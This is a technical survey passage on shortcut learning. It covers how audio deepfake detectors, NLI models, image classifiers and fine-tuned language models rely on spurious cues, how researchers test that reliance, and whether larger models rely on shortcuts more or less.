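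A similar difficulty can arise when someone extracts a cue before giving it to the small model. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks on sets of small pictures, each containing a sloping line. The label depended on whether the number of downward-sloping lines was odd or even. The network learned the task quickly when it also received feedback on the slope in each picture. With only the final label, it succeeded on sets of one or two pictures but failed completely on sets of three, even after eight times as many training steps.

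A cue-only model given the three slopes as numbers would have just eight combinations to learn, so we couldn't use its success to predict what a network would learn from the pictures. Recognising one slope is easy, but it doesn't help the network predict the label until it can also recognise the slopes in the other two pictures.

Gradient descent can learn to measure the length of a silence gradually, because even a rough measurement predicts the label better than guessing, and each small improvement in the measurement makes the prediction slightly better.

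## How can one tell whether a trained model uses the cue?

Training on the same data can produce models that follow different rules, so researchers need to test the trained model to tell whether it uses the cue. They can compare its performance on examples where the cue is right and examples where the cue is wrong, or change the cue and see whether the model's output changes.

### Conflict cases

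The comparison needs no new data. Researchers measure the model's accuracy separately on conflict cases and on examples where the cue is right.

Suppose a task has two labels and the cue is right in 85% of cases. A large model is 97% accurate where the cue is right and 84% accurate where it is wrong, so its overall accuracy is 0.85 × 97% + 0.15 × 84%, or about 95%. A model that followed only the cue would score 100% and 0% on these two groups, for 85% overall, while one that ignored the cue would score about the same on both if the groups were equally hard. The large model does much more than follow the cue, but the 13-point gap suggests that the cue has some influence.

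To interpret the gap, suppose the large model copies the cue on a random share *q* of cases and ignores it on the rest, where its accuracy is *a*. Its accuracy is then *q* + (1 − *q*)*a* where the cue is right and (1 − *q*)*a* where it is wrong. The gap is therefore *q*, so under this assumption the large model copies the cue on 13% of cases and is about 97% accurate on the others. Real networks usually weigh cues together instead of switching between them, so *q* is only a summary of the cue's influence.

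Conflict cases are rare when the cue is good, which makes the gap hard to measure. With 1,000 independent test cases, only 150 are conflict cases, and the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 6 points. With 100 test cases, the margin is about 19 points, so a 13-point gap could easily be due to chance.

The gap could also arise because conflict cases are harder for other reasons. In ASVspoof 2019, many fakes with realistic silences come from voice conversion, which starts from a real recording. A detector that ignored silence might still do worse on these fakes.

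Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, checked this by training each model twice, once normally and once with extra weight on examples from small groups so that using the cue no longer helped in training. They then compared the probability the two versions gave to the correct labels in the worst-performing group. The logarithm of the ratio, *K*, is positive if that group does better when training penalises use of the cue.

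Accuracy is similarly uneven across groups in Waterbirds and NICO++, another image benchmark, with standard deviations of 12.7 and 11.1 percentage points. But *K* is 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, so the cue probably explains the unevenness only in Waterbirds. A low *K* is weaker evidence than a high one, because the reweighted model may have memorised the few examples in the small groups.

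Other comparisons with the cue-only model are even weaker evidence that a model uses the cue. Two models can be equally accurate, or make mistakes on the same examples, without using the same cue. In the worked example, the large model makes about 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and 24 of them are conflict cases, which the cue-only model also gets wrong. That is 48% of its mistakes, though conflict cases are only 15% of the data. This overlap reflects the same pattern as the 13-point gap, so it has the same possible explanations and isn't new evidence of reliance.

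### Planting a cue

Researchers can avoid the problem of harder examples by choosing which examples carry the cue. Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) did this with ASVspoof 2019 in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*. They processed every training recording of one class, for example with MP3 compression or added white noise, and left the other class unprocessed. In the test set, they processed the same class for the matching arrangement and the opposite class for the reversed arrangement.

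A Gaussian mixture model had an EER of 7.92% on the original recordings. With MP3 compression as the cue, its EER was 0.00% in the matching arrangements and 98% to 100% in the reversed ones. An EER near 100% means the detector rated nearly every fake as more genuine than nearly every real recording, which it did because it had learned to recognise compression.

The paper prints identical results for its two neural networks, which is probably an error. *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes* (Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues, 2025) provides clearer results for AASIST, along with a valuable control. The table below gives EERs, all on test sets in which only the real recordings had been processed. Some detectors were trained on the original recordings, and others on data in which only the fakes had been processed.

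| Processing | Mixture model, original training | Mixture model, processed fakes | AASIST, original training | AASIST, processed fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 61.26% | 97.85% | 3.96% | 36.03% |
| White noise | 32.28% | 99.99% | 13.27% | 99.95% |
| Loudness adjusted | 8.32% | 9.00% | 2.38% | 9.88% |
| Silences blanked | 87.18% | 90.53% | 1.82% | 27.06% |
| μ-law encoding | 12.92% | 82.02% | 1.60% | 1.64% |

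In tests with white noise, AASIST's equal error rate was 13.27% after the original training and 99.95% after training on noisy fakes. The second version had learned to treat noise as a sign that audio was fake. Damage to the test audio can't explain the difference, since it was the same kind for both versions.

The mixture model's results for blanked silences show why the control matters. The model trained with the planted cue had an EER of 90.53%, but this alone doesn't show that it learned the cue, because the version trained without the cue did almost as badly. Blanking already caused that version to mistake real recordings for fake ones, perhaps because it relied on the natural content of silences.

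The last row bears on the argument from small models because the mixture model's success with a cue didn't predict that AASIST would use it. μ-law encoding, a simple method of audio compression, leaves slight rounding errors in the sound. The mixture model relied heavily on these errors, while AASIST, trained on the same planted cue, hardly used them. AASIST's training included random noise and distortion, which may have hidden the errors.

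These experiments show what detectors do with a cue that marks every recording in a class, but not which natural cues a detector uses after training on the original data.

### Separating the influences on a score

An EER summarises thousands of scores in one number. Sahidullah and colleagues also analysed the scores themselves with a *linear mixed-effects model*, a form of regression that separates consistent effects from variation between groups. In simplified form, it is

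score = μ + *dy* + cue effect + speaker effect + attack effect + remainder,

where *y* is 1 for real recordings and 0 for fakes, μ is a baseline, and *d* is how well the detector separates the classes apart from the cue.

A simpler version, without the speaker and attack effects, describes the planted cues. The average scores of real and fake recordings differ by *d* + 2β in the matching arrangements and *d* − 2β in the reversed ones, where β is the strength of the cue effect. For the mixture model with MP3 compression, *d* is 0.287 and β is 0.513 on standardised scores, so the differences are 1.31 and −0.74. In the reversed arrangements, then, fakes score higher than real recordings on average. For loudness, β is only 0.002, so reversing the cue changes almost nothing.

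The full version can analyse the original, unedited recordings. The researchers trained a cue-only model on the proportion of each recording that contains no speech, then used its output to help explain the main detectors' scores. They did the same with an estimate of background noise. For AASIST, the slopes for the silence model were 3.89 among real recordings and −1.49 among fakes, while those for the noise model were only −0.18 and −0.07.

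Including the attack effect matters because each speech generator has its own typical silences. Without it, the regression could attribute differences between generators to silence. For AASIST, the variance between attacks was 2.71, compared with 0.51 between speakers.

Sahidullah and colleagues interpret the larger slopes as a stronger influence of silence. But if AASIST treated realistic silences as a sign of real speech, its scores should rise with them in both real and fake speech. The negative slope among fakes doesn't fit this explanation. Even two positive slopes would show only an association, since silence may accompany something else that the detector uses.

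### Changing a cue that is already there

To test reliance on a natural cue, researchers have to change it in the trained model's input. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) set out when such a test is informative in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*. Their causal graph starts with the way a recording came about, through a human voice or a speech generator, and divides the influences on the sound into three:

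- **Intrinsic artefacts (*Z*)** are traces of the synthesis itself, such as irregularities in the sound wave. These are core features.
- **Pipeline artefacts (*C_d*)** come from incidental choices, such as trimming silence. These are possible shortcuts.
- **Channel effects (*C_i*)**, such as those of a telephone codec, have nothing to do with whether the speech is real.

By their definition, a detector has a shortcut dependency if *C_d* predicts the label in the training data and the detector's internal representation contains information about *C_d* beyond what *Z* provides. Adding silence to a finished recording changes *C_d* but can't change the traces of synthesis already in the speech. They attribute any drop in performance after this edit to the shortcut, as long as the edit hasn't hidden *Z*.

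The researchers tested several versions of a detector built on XLS-R. They used thirteen edits, which added silence or noise at either end of a recording, removed bands of frequencies, added background noise or changed the volume. They applied each edit to the fake recordings alone and then to both fake and real ones. They kept the detector's threshold fixed and measured its *detection cost*, a weighted combination of its two kinds of error.

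Adding four seconds of digital silence before the fakes raised the cost to about 65 times its original value for a version trained with the silences intact. For a version trained with random silence trimming, the cost rose by only 49%. The paper concludes that versions trained this way are "fully decoupled" from the shortcut.

The ratios exaggerate the difference because the original costs were so far apart. The edit raised the cost from 0.004 to about 0.26 without trimming, and from 0.203 to about 0.30 with it. These increases, about 0.25 and 0.10, still suggest that trimming reduced reliance on silence but didn't remove it. For another version with trimming, whose training data also included ASVspoof 5, the cost rose from 0.26 to about 0.91 when both classes began with four seconds of noise.

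Four seconds is also much longer than the silences in the training data and almost the entire length of the detector's input. If the researchers shortened recordings after adding the silence, silence at the start would have pushed nearly all the speech out of the input. Adding silence at the end is a safer test because the start of the speech remains. This raised the cost of the version trained with silences to about 45 times its original value, so that version probably did use silence.

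The opposite problem arose when the researchers removed all sound below 2 kHz from both classes. The cost rose sharply for every version. They attribute this to the loss of genuine signs of synthesis, since much of the speech lies in that range.

### Encoding a cue without using it

Rubio and colleagues also found that added silence moved the detector's internal representations of real and fake recordings closer together. They call this definitive proof of their second condition, but that condition concerns what information the representation *encodes*. A model *uses* that information only if changing it would change the output.

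Researchers usually use a probe to test whether a model encodes a piece of information. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a way to test whether the model also uses it, by removing the information from a language model's representation and measuring the effect on its predictions. It found that a probe's success was a poor guide to whether the model used the information.

The detector in *VeriSpoof* (2026) encodes a cue that its answers don't always use. It passes audio through an encoder and then to a language model, which answers questions about the recording. One question was which of two systems had generated the speech. Probes on the encoder's output could identify the system with 84% to 90% accuracy, whichever language model the researchers attached. The language models' answers ranged from 52% accuracy, close to chance, to 86%. Elabid and Arar's results for silence length in WavLM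 show the same gap between encoding and use.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for the difference between information that can be decoded from the language model Gemma-2-9B and information the model uses. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks internal activity into many separate features, to identify the features relied on by a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They then removed small sets of features and counted how often the model's answer changed between "True" and "False".

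Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed up to 27% of answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model gave valid answers throughout, so the edits hadn't simply broken it. However, the researchers had chosen the shared features partly for their estimated effect on the output. When they chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller. Removing the shared features changed 12.2% of answers, and removing the probe features changed 8.5%.

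*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that a more powerful edit to a model's internal activity may remove the target information more completely but also cause more "collateral damage" to other information. When other information is damaged, a change in the output is weak evidence that the model uses the target information.

### When an edit changes more than the cue

Edits to the input have the same weakness. They may remove core information or make the input unlike anything in training, and either could lower accuracy in a model that doesn't use the cue. The silence-trimming experiments showed that even restoring natural silences can worsen the performance of a detector trained without them.

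One control is to make a similar edit without the suspected cue. Zhang and colleagues did this when they attached white noise instead of real silence to fakes, which barely affected SENet. Another control is to compare differently trained models on the same edited test data, as in the table of planted cues.

Training a model on edited examples is less useful for diagnosis. In *VeriSpoof*, half a second of digital silence made an early version of the detector label 12.4% of real ASVspoof 5 recordings as fake. After training that applied the same kinds of processing to both classes, the figure was 4.0%. *VeriSpoof* concludes that this removed a shortcut. But the training also made digital silence familiar, so the improvement doesn't show whether the original detector relied on a shortcut or made errors because the silence was unfamiliar.

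A conclusion can reverse depending on how much core information an edit removes. Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and convolutional networks usually named the object that the texture came from. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the texture also filled the background, which gave texture an advantage. They instead weakened one property at a time. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. They concluded that the network relied mainly on local shape. The shuffled pictures still contained much of the information needed for the task, since people kept 76% of their accuracy on them.

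Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that the two edits may not do equal damage. They used a fixed set of hand-designed image features to measure how much each edit weakened the distinctions between categories, then compared edits with similar scores. In this comparison, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring texture than from distorting shape. They also replaced shuffling with a smoother distortion, which may account for some of the reversal. They add that pictures with conflicting cues show which cue a network follows when the cues conflict, but not how much it needs that cue for ordinary pictures.

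A complementary test keeps the cue fixed and changes the core information. In a language-inference task, for example, researchers can edit the premise so that the correct answer changes. If the model's answer stays the same, the model isn't using the premise properly, though it may be relying on a cue other than the suspected one.

The cleanest edits provably change neither the correct answer nor the core information. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) describes one for models that predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a problem. Both algorithms search for the lowest value of a function using only the order of the values, so stretching the scale without changing the order can't affect either algorithm. The researchers reran both algorithms and confirmed that stretching left the results unchanged on all 240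 test problems.

The stretching did change 23 of the 59 features that the model received. The model's R², the share of the variation in the results that it explained, fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model trained on only the 36 unaffected features had an R² of 0.45 before and after. The full model also received those 36 features, so it had the information to do at least as well, but it relied on features whose values had changed. The comparison with the 36-feature model became inconclusive when the researchers accounted for the test problems coming from only 24 underlying functions. However, the identical results for the algorithms still rule out a change in the correct answers.

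## Do larger models rely on shortcuts more or less?

Larger models sometimes rely on shortcuts more than smaller ones trained on the same data, and sometimes less. Many comparisons vary the architecture or pretraining as well as size. The clearest harm from size alone appears only with one training method.

### A larger model on the fake-news articles

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* compared the language model DistilBERT with the best of four linear classifiers on the collection whose subject field reveals every label. Neither model received that field, and both used the same articles in the same splits. On a random split, DistilBERT did slightly better.

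Another split used different topics for training and testing. The models trained on political news. In the test set, the real articles were world news, and the fakes came from three subjects absent from training. DistilBERT's results fell much further than the linear model's.

| Measure | Linear, random split | DistilBERT, random split | Linear, new topics | DistilBERT, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
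| F1 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 0.807 | 0.259 |
| F1, class shares matched | 0.991 | 0.999 | 0.943 | 0.689 |
| Average precision | 0.9995 | 1.000 | 0.948 | 0.871 |

The second row corrects for a change in the mix of articles. Fakes made up 46% of the random test set but only 12% of the new-topic set, which had about 1,310 fakes and 9,710 real articles. The linear model caught 95% of the fakes in the new-topic set and wrongly flagged about 5.5% of the real articles. Because there were so many real articles, this produced about 530 false alarms, or 30% of everything the model flagged.

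The correction keeps all the fakes and draws a random sample of about 1,530 real articles, which brings the share of fakes back to 46%. At the same false-alarm rate of 5.5%, the linear model makes about 84 false alarms, and its F1 rises from 0.81 to 0.94. Most of its apparent collapse therefore came from the mix of real and fake articles. The correction helps DistilBERT much less, because DistilBERT flagged about 77% of the real articles.

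*Average precision* doesn't require choosing a threshold. With the articles ranked from most to least suspicious, it takes the share of fakes among the articles up to and including each fake, and averages those shares. The mix of real and fake articles affects this measure, although the audit treats it as unaffected. A random ranking would score about 0.46 on the first test set and 0.12 on the second, so the drop from 1.000 to 0.871 overstates how much DistilBERT lost. The two models can still be compared fairly on the same test set, where the linear model ranked the articles better.

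DistilBERT's average precision varied a lot between training runs. Its mean over five runs was 0.861, and even its best, 0.923, was below the linear model's 0.9475. But logistic regression, another of the four linear classifiers, scored only 0.902. DistilBERT's best run beat that, and the gap between 0.902 and DistilBERT's mean could be due to chance, so the result depends partly on which small model one picks.

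The audit concludes that DistilBERT's extra capacity let it exploit the shortcut more efficiently. That is plausible, but no experiment in the audit varied capacity alone. DistilBERT also had a different architecture from the linear model, was pretrained on other text, and received punctuation and digits that the linear model did not. Its training used standard settings without tuning. The split changed the publishers' sections and the time of collection along with the topic, so DistilBERT may have relied on house style or may have treated unfamiliar subjects as fake. On a chronological split, where house style stayed much the same, DistilBERT again did slightly better than the linear model.

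Neither model had learned to tell true statements from false ones. The audit trained both of them, and logistic regression, on the whole collection and tested them on LIAR, a set of 1,267 short political statements that fact-checkers had rated. It measured how often a model gives a randomly chosen false statement a higher score than a randomly chosen true one, which would be 50% by guessing. The result was 54% for logistic regression, 56% for the other linear model and 57% for DistilBERT. All three were less accurate than labelling every statement true. Because they were all close to guessing, the test can't show which one relies most on shortcuts. The statements also average 18 words, against 415 for the articles, so the change of format may explain part of the failure.

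### Three sizes with the same fine-tuning data

Tülu 3, a family of open language models from the research institute Ai2, allows a cleaner comparison. Its three versions, with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, all start from pretrained Llama 3.1 models and then train on the same roughly 940,000 examples of prompts and good responses.

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) looked for accidental correlations in those examples. For instance, "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, and 85% of those uses are in a single programming dataset. Tülu 3 sometimes answers elaborately worded questions with code that nobody asked for.

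To test how strongly a model has learned such a correlation, the researchers add the suspected trigger to ordinary prompts without changing the task, then measure how much more often the model shows the associated behaviour. One correlation linked questions in Malay or Indonesian to very short answers. The researchers asked the models simple questions in English, such as how many planets there are, then asked the same questions in Malay and compared the number of short answers.

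They ran this test at all three model sizes, for this correlation and two others. One linked the phrase "Write a Python function" to code without an introductory sentence, and the other linked a character's backstory in a maths problem to a particular layout of the solution. Every model had learned all three correlations to a significant degree. The smallest had learned them most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size.

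Three correlations are too few to establish a trend, and the way the researchers selected them may have favoured the pattern they found. Their main test case was the 8-billion-weight model. If they chose correlations that were strong in that model, it would tend to look worse than the other models for that reason alone. The result is better evidence that accidental correlations survive a fifty-fold increase in size than that the increase weakens them.

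Murray and colleagues also built a tool that searches for prompts on which a model behaves inappropriately, and ran it on commercial models of late 2025. Of the prompts it produced, 52% led Claude Haiku 4.5 to wrongly contradict the user, compared with 39% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5, the largest of the three. The ranking within this family changed for unwanted computer code, where the figures were 28%, 15% and 32% respectively. Because the tool searches for failures, these aren't rates in ordinary use, and the companies' training data aren't public.

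Reliance on cues in the prompt shows a similar split. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how much language models favour words that have just appeared in their context, using two model families that ranged from 111 million to 13 billion weights. The largest models were four times as resistant to false statements in the context as the smallest, but twice as likely to copy arbitrary words from it. Neither tendency is a shortcut learned from labels, but the results show that one kind of reliance can grow with size while another shrinks in the same models.

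### When extra size does harm

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) is a major source of the idea that larger models rely more on shortcuts. An *overparameterised* model is larger than it needs to be to fit every training example.

The researchers used Waterbirds, where the shortcut cue is the background, and the blond-hair task in CelebA, where it is gender. For CelebA, they varied the width of a ten-layer ResNet. For Waterbirds, they trained logistic regression on random combinations of a frozen, pretrained network's outputs and varied the number of combinations from 1 to 10,000.

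They also *reweighted* the training data, giving each combination of label and cue the same total weight, so the few blond men in CelebA counted as much as the many men with other hair colours. This is a common remedy for shortcuts, and it requires the cue to be labelled.

With reweighting, small models did better than large ones on the worst group. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to fit all the training data had errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with 42.4% for the best large model. Large models had lower average error, so someone choosing by overall accuracy alone would have picked a large model.

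A small model can't fit every example. Reweighting makes mistakes on conflict cases count more, so the small model does best by learning a rule that works for all groups. A large model can follow the cue and memorise the exceptions, which brings its training error to zero on both kinds of example. In the linear case the researchers analyse, once a model can fit every example, the group weights don't affect the final learned rule.

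Sagawa and colleagues, like Puli and colleagues, argue that the model memorises the conflict cases instead of learning the core feature because training is biased towards small weights. Memorising requires larger weights, so training favours whichever rule leaves fewer examples to memorise. In Sagawa and colleagues' simulation, 300 of the 3,000 training examples were conflict cases. The cue was almost free of noise, but the core feature was noisy enough that even the best rule based on it would misclassify about 16% of examples. A model that followed the cue therefore had 300 examples to memorise, compared with roughly 480 if it followed the core feature, so training favoured the cue.

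The simulation was consistent with this count. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the large models' error levelled off at around 55%. The researchers also proved a version of the result for linear models with many noise inputs. If at most one example in 2,001 is a conflict case, and the cue is much less noisy than the core feature, a large enough model gets at least two-thirds of some group wrong.

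Other work supports the premise that larger models memorise more. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes language models pretrained on data to which benchmark questions had been deliberately added. The larger the model, the more this contamination affected its scores.

Without reweighting, the same kinds of model had worst-group errors above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds, whether they were small or large. Models relied on the cue at every size, so extra size had undone the benefit of reweighting rather than created the reliance.

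### Ordinary training

Most developers don't know which of their examples are conflict cases, so they can't reweight them. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied that situation in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They varied the depth and width of several image networks and of the language model BERT, with and without pretraining, and trained them all in the ordinary way.

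Larger models did not do clearly worse on the worst group in any setting. Size had almost no effect without pretraining, but larger pretrained models did better on two of the four tasks. On Waterbirds, a 152-layer ResNet cut the worst-group error by about 18% compared with an 18-layer one. Larger versions of BERT also did better on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are a cue for contradiction. Size made no significant difference on the two CelebA tasks, recognising blond hair and recognising lipstick, even with pretraining.

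These results agree with those of Sagawa and colleagues where the two papers overlap, although they are often contrasted. Both papers found that larger models do no worse on the worst group under ordinary training. This is partly because accuracy on that group is already so low. On Waterbirds, Pham and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% with ordinary training, compared with 84.6% in earlier work that used group labels.

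The synthetic experiments of Hermann and colleagues are harder to reconcile with this, because deeper networks had a stronger bias towards the more available feature. But those networks had no pretraining, and the experiments measured bias relative to an ideal classifier, not accuracy on the worst group. A model's bias could increase while its worst-group accuracy stays near its floor.

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that larger models generally do better on the worst group when researchers combine suitable pretraining with *class balancing*, which gives each class equal weight and doesn't require labels for the cue. It also reports that overparameterisation can still do harm, and that the choice of balancing method makes a large difference.

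### Comparing image models

Counting shortcuts is a further problem in studies of image models. Any image can be broken down into wave patterns of different frequencies, where low frequencies carry broad shapes and high ones carry fine detail. A *frequency shortcut* is a small set of these patterns that is enough for a model to recognise a class.

In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) searched for such sets in four models that classify photographs into 1,000 classes. For each class, they found the roughly 5% of frequencies most useful to the model and removed the rest from the test pictures. The table shows how many classes each model still recognised in more than half of their pictures.

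| Model | Type | Classes recognised from about 5% of frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Convolutional | 22 |
| ResNet50 | Convolutional, larger | 33 |
| ViT-B | Transformer | 54 |
| CCT | Transformer with convolutional layers | 142 |

The larger ResNet has more frequency shortcuts than the smaller one. But CCT, which has by far the most, is much smaller than ViT-B. CCT also correctly classified 57.7% of pictures degraded by noise, blur and similar damage, compared with 48.9% for ResNet50, although the two were about equally accurate on normal pictures.

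The count shows that a few frequencies are enough for a model, not that the model needs them. A model that is good at recognising damaged pictures will also tend to recognise pictures with 95% of their frequencies missing, and this method would count that skill as a shortcut. The researchers note that CCT seems to use other information as well. The shortcuts did matter in one test, which used paintings, cartoons and other renditions where the usual textures are missing or different. The models did worse there on classes with shortcuts than on those without.

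On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the trend with size was the opposite. An 18-layer ResNet recognised at least 60% of the pictures in six classes from about 15% of the frequencies. A 34-layer network did so in three classes and a 50-layer network in two. In one of those two classes, airplanes, the share of pictures recognised still rose with size, from 71% to over 99%.

The search method can create an apparent difference between model sizes. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) reported in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* that ResNet18 could recognise 80% of zebras from a few frequencies and ResNet50 only 16%. They took this as a sign that the larger network had partly avoided the shortcut, but their method tested one frequency at a time. The 2025 study searched for combinations of frequencies and found a shortcut in ResNet50 that the earlier search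 had missed, a set from which the network recognised 78% of zebras, compared with 70% for ResNet18.

Architecture can also matter more than size. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* describes an experiment on four image datasets in which a small white patch appeared in a different place for each class. The researchers compared accuracy with and without the patch. Vision transformers relied on it most, feed-forward networks less, and convolutional networks least.

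One possible reason is that transformers usually receive the position of each part of a picture as an input, while convolutional networks have to infer it from effects near the border. The 2026 version of the study tested this by removing the position input. According to its results section, the transformers then behaved much more like convolutional networks. According to its abstract, the opposite happened, and transformers without the position input ignored the real content of the pictures the most. All the architectures also relied more on the patch when the training steps were larger, so a ranking of architectures may partly reflect the settings chosen for each.

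### What explains the differences

The share of conflict cases in the training data is the explanation with the best experimental support. Sagawa and colleagues discarded training examples at random until every combination of label and cue was equally common, which left only 3.4% of the CelebA data. With this small, balanced set, larger networks did better on the worst group as well as on average. A large network's worst-group error was 15.1%, compared with more than 60% when it was trained on the full, reweighted data. The rarest group had as many examples as before but made up a larger share of the total, so a network that followed the cue no longer had only a few exceptions to memorise.

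Murray and colleagues ran a similar test on a language model. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples reject a false claim about an invention, such as the claim implied by asking when James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to reject true claims in the same form, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Retraining with fewer of these examples, or with added examples that accept true claims, reduced the mistake. The cue here is the form of the question, and the added examples are conflict cases for it.

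This explanation doesn't account for all the results. In the experiments by Pham and colleagues, the rarest group made up 0.7% of the training examples in MultiNLI, 1.2% in Waterbirds and 2.8% in the lipstick task. Larger pretrained models improved on MultiNLI and Waterbirds but not on the lipstick task, where the rarest group's share was largest.

The strength of the cue also matters, at least in simulations. When Sagawa and colleagues made the cue noisier and left the core feature unchanged, the harm from extra size shrank. Small models beat large ones only if the cue was at least as clear a signal as the core feature. When they replaced the cue with pure noise, the harm disappeared. A strong cue also helps any model that uses it to predict more accurately on data like the training set. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a class of regression models,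 a trade-off between avoiding the cue and minimising error on such data. A larger model that reduces this error further may therefore rely on the cue more.

Regularisation helps under some conditions. Strong weight decay, which stops a large model from fitting every example, lowered the worst-group error of Sagawa and colleagues' large models when they also reweighted the data. With ordinary training, it left that error unchanged or raised it. Even with both weight decay and reweighting, the best network for CelebA was a small one. The penalties on large outputs that Puli and colleagues tested helped without reweighting, so the kind of regularisation matters too. In the fake-news audit, logistic regression did worse than the other linear models on new topics. The audit suggests that its stronger regularisation made it rely more on cues that don't transfer, but this is a conjecture, since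 the audit didn't vary the regularisation.

Pham and colleagues showed that increasing model size helped only when the models were pretrained, but they left the reason to future work. Perhaps pretraining makes some core features easier to extract, and larger models benefit more. The photographs used to pretrain the image networks include dozens of kinds of bird, but none is labelled by hair colour. This explanation would fit the improvement on Waterbirds and the lack of one on CelebA's blond-hair task, though none of these experiments tested it.

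DistilBERT was also pretrained, but it still did worse than the linear model on new topics. The audit's explanation is that the collection has no false articles by the news agency and no true ones by the other outlets, so a model would get the same training score by recognising the publisher as by recognising the truth. Testing this explanation would require a collection with both true and false articles from the same publishers.

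## Do models ignore the rest of the input when a shortcut would suffice?

A model can rely on a shortcut and still use the rest of its input. The clearest evidence comes from *natural language inference* (NLI), in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors".

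### Guessing the label from one sentence

In SNLI, one of the largest NLI datasets, a model can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone, even though the label describes how two sentences relate. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a network on hypotheses without their premises. It labelled 69.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a more varied successor to SNLI, it scored about 55%. It did better than always choosing the most common label on six of the ten datasets tested. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, got 67.0% on SNLI with a much simpler classifier that used only the words and pairs of words in the hypothesis.

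The cue comes from how people wrote the hypotheses. Paid workers saw a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label, and many used the same methods. For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "animal" for "dog", or removed numbers. For neutral hypotheses, they added a plausible detail or a purpose, which made the sentences longer. For contradictions, they used words like "nobody", or wrote that the people in the photo were asleep, which contradicts almost any activity. Gururangan and colleagues trace some of these habits to the instructions, whose example used the general words "animals" and "outdoors" and the purpose "to catch a stick".

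Language models leave even stronger cues than human workers when they write SNLI hypotheses. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three language models the SNLI workers' instructions and had them write new hypotheses for a third of the training premises. A version of BERT that saw only the hypotheses scored 86% to 96% on the models' hypotheses, compared with 72% on the human-written ones. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times.

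A high hypothesis-only score doesn't always come from a flaw in the dataset. In one of the ten datasets, Poliak and colleagues' network correctly classified "experts" as sentient and "the campaign" as not sentient, which is knowledge about the world that a good model should have. A partial-input baseline measures everything that the remaining input reveals, including legitimate information.

### What researchers concluded

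Many researchers dismissed the scores of full-input models because of these results. The hypothesis alone was enough to get two-thirds of the answers right, so perhaps the models had learned the giveaway words rather than how to reason from a premise. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that leading models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts in the hypothesis".

"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" divided the SNLI test set into easy examples, which a hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and hard examples, which it had mislabelled. The paper then tested three models that were given both the premise and the hypothesis. The best, DIIN, was 93.4% accurate on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The other two were 21 and 23 points less accurate on the hard examples than on the easy ones.

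The 20.7-point gap suggests that DIIN relies somewhat on the cue, but its 72.7% score on hard examples is high for a model that ignores the premise. A model that copied the hypothesis-only classifier would get every hard example wrong. If DIIN copied it on a random share of cases, that share would be about 21% given the gap, and its accuracy on the rest would be about 92%. Some hard examples probably have doubtful labels, so 21% may overstate DIIN's reliance on the cue.

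Gururangan and colleagues also attribute most of the models' success to the easy examples. Easy examples do account for about 72% of DIIN's correct answers, but that is only slightly more than their 67% share of the test set.

### A shortcut that uses both sentences

Hypothesis-only models can't detect cues that require comparing the two sentences. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, while 0.2% of other hypotheses do. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) suggests that the crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses saved effort by reusing the premise's words. A model could therefore do well by answering "entailment" whenever all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise.

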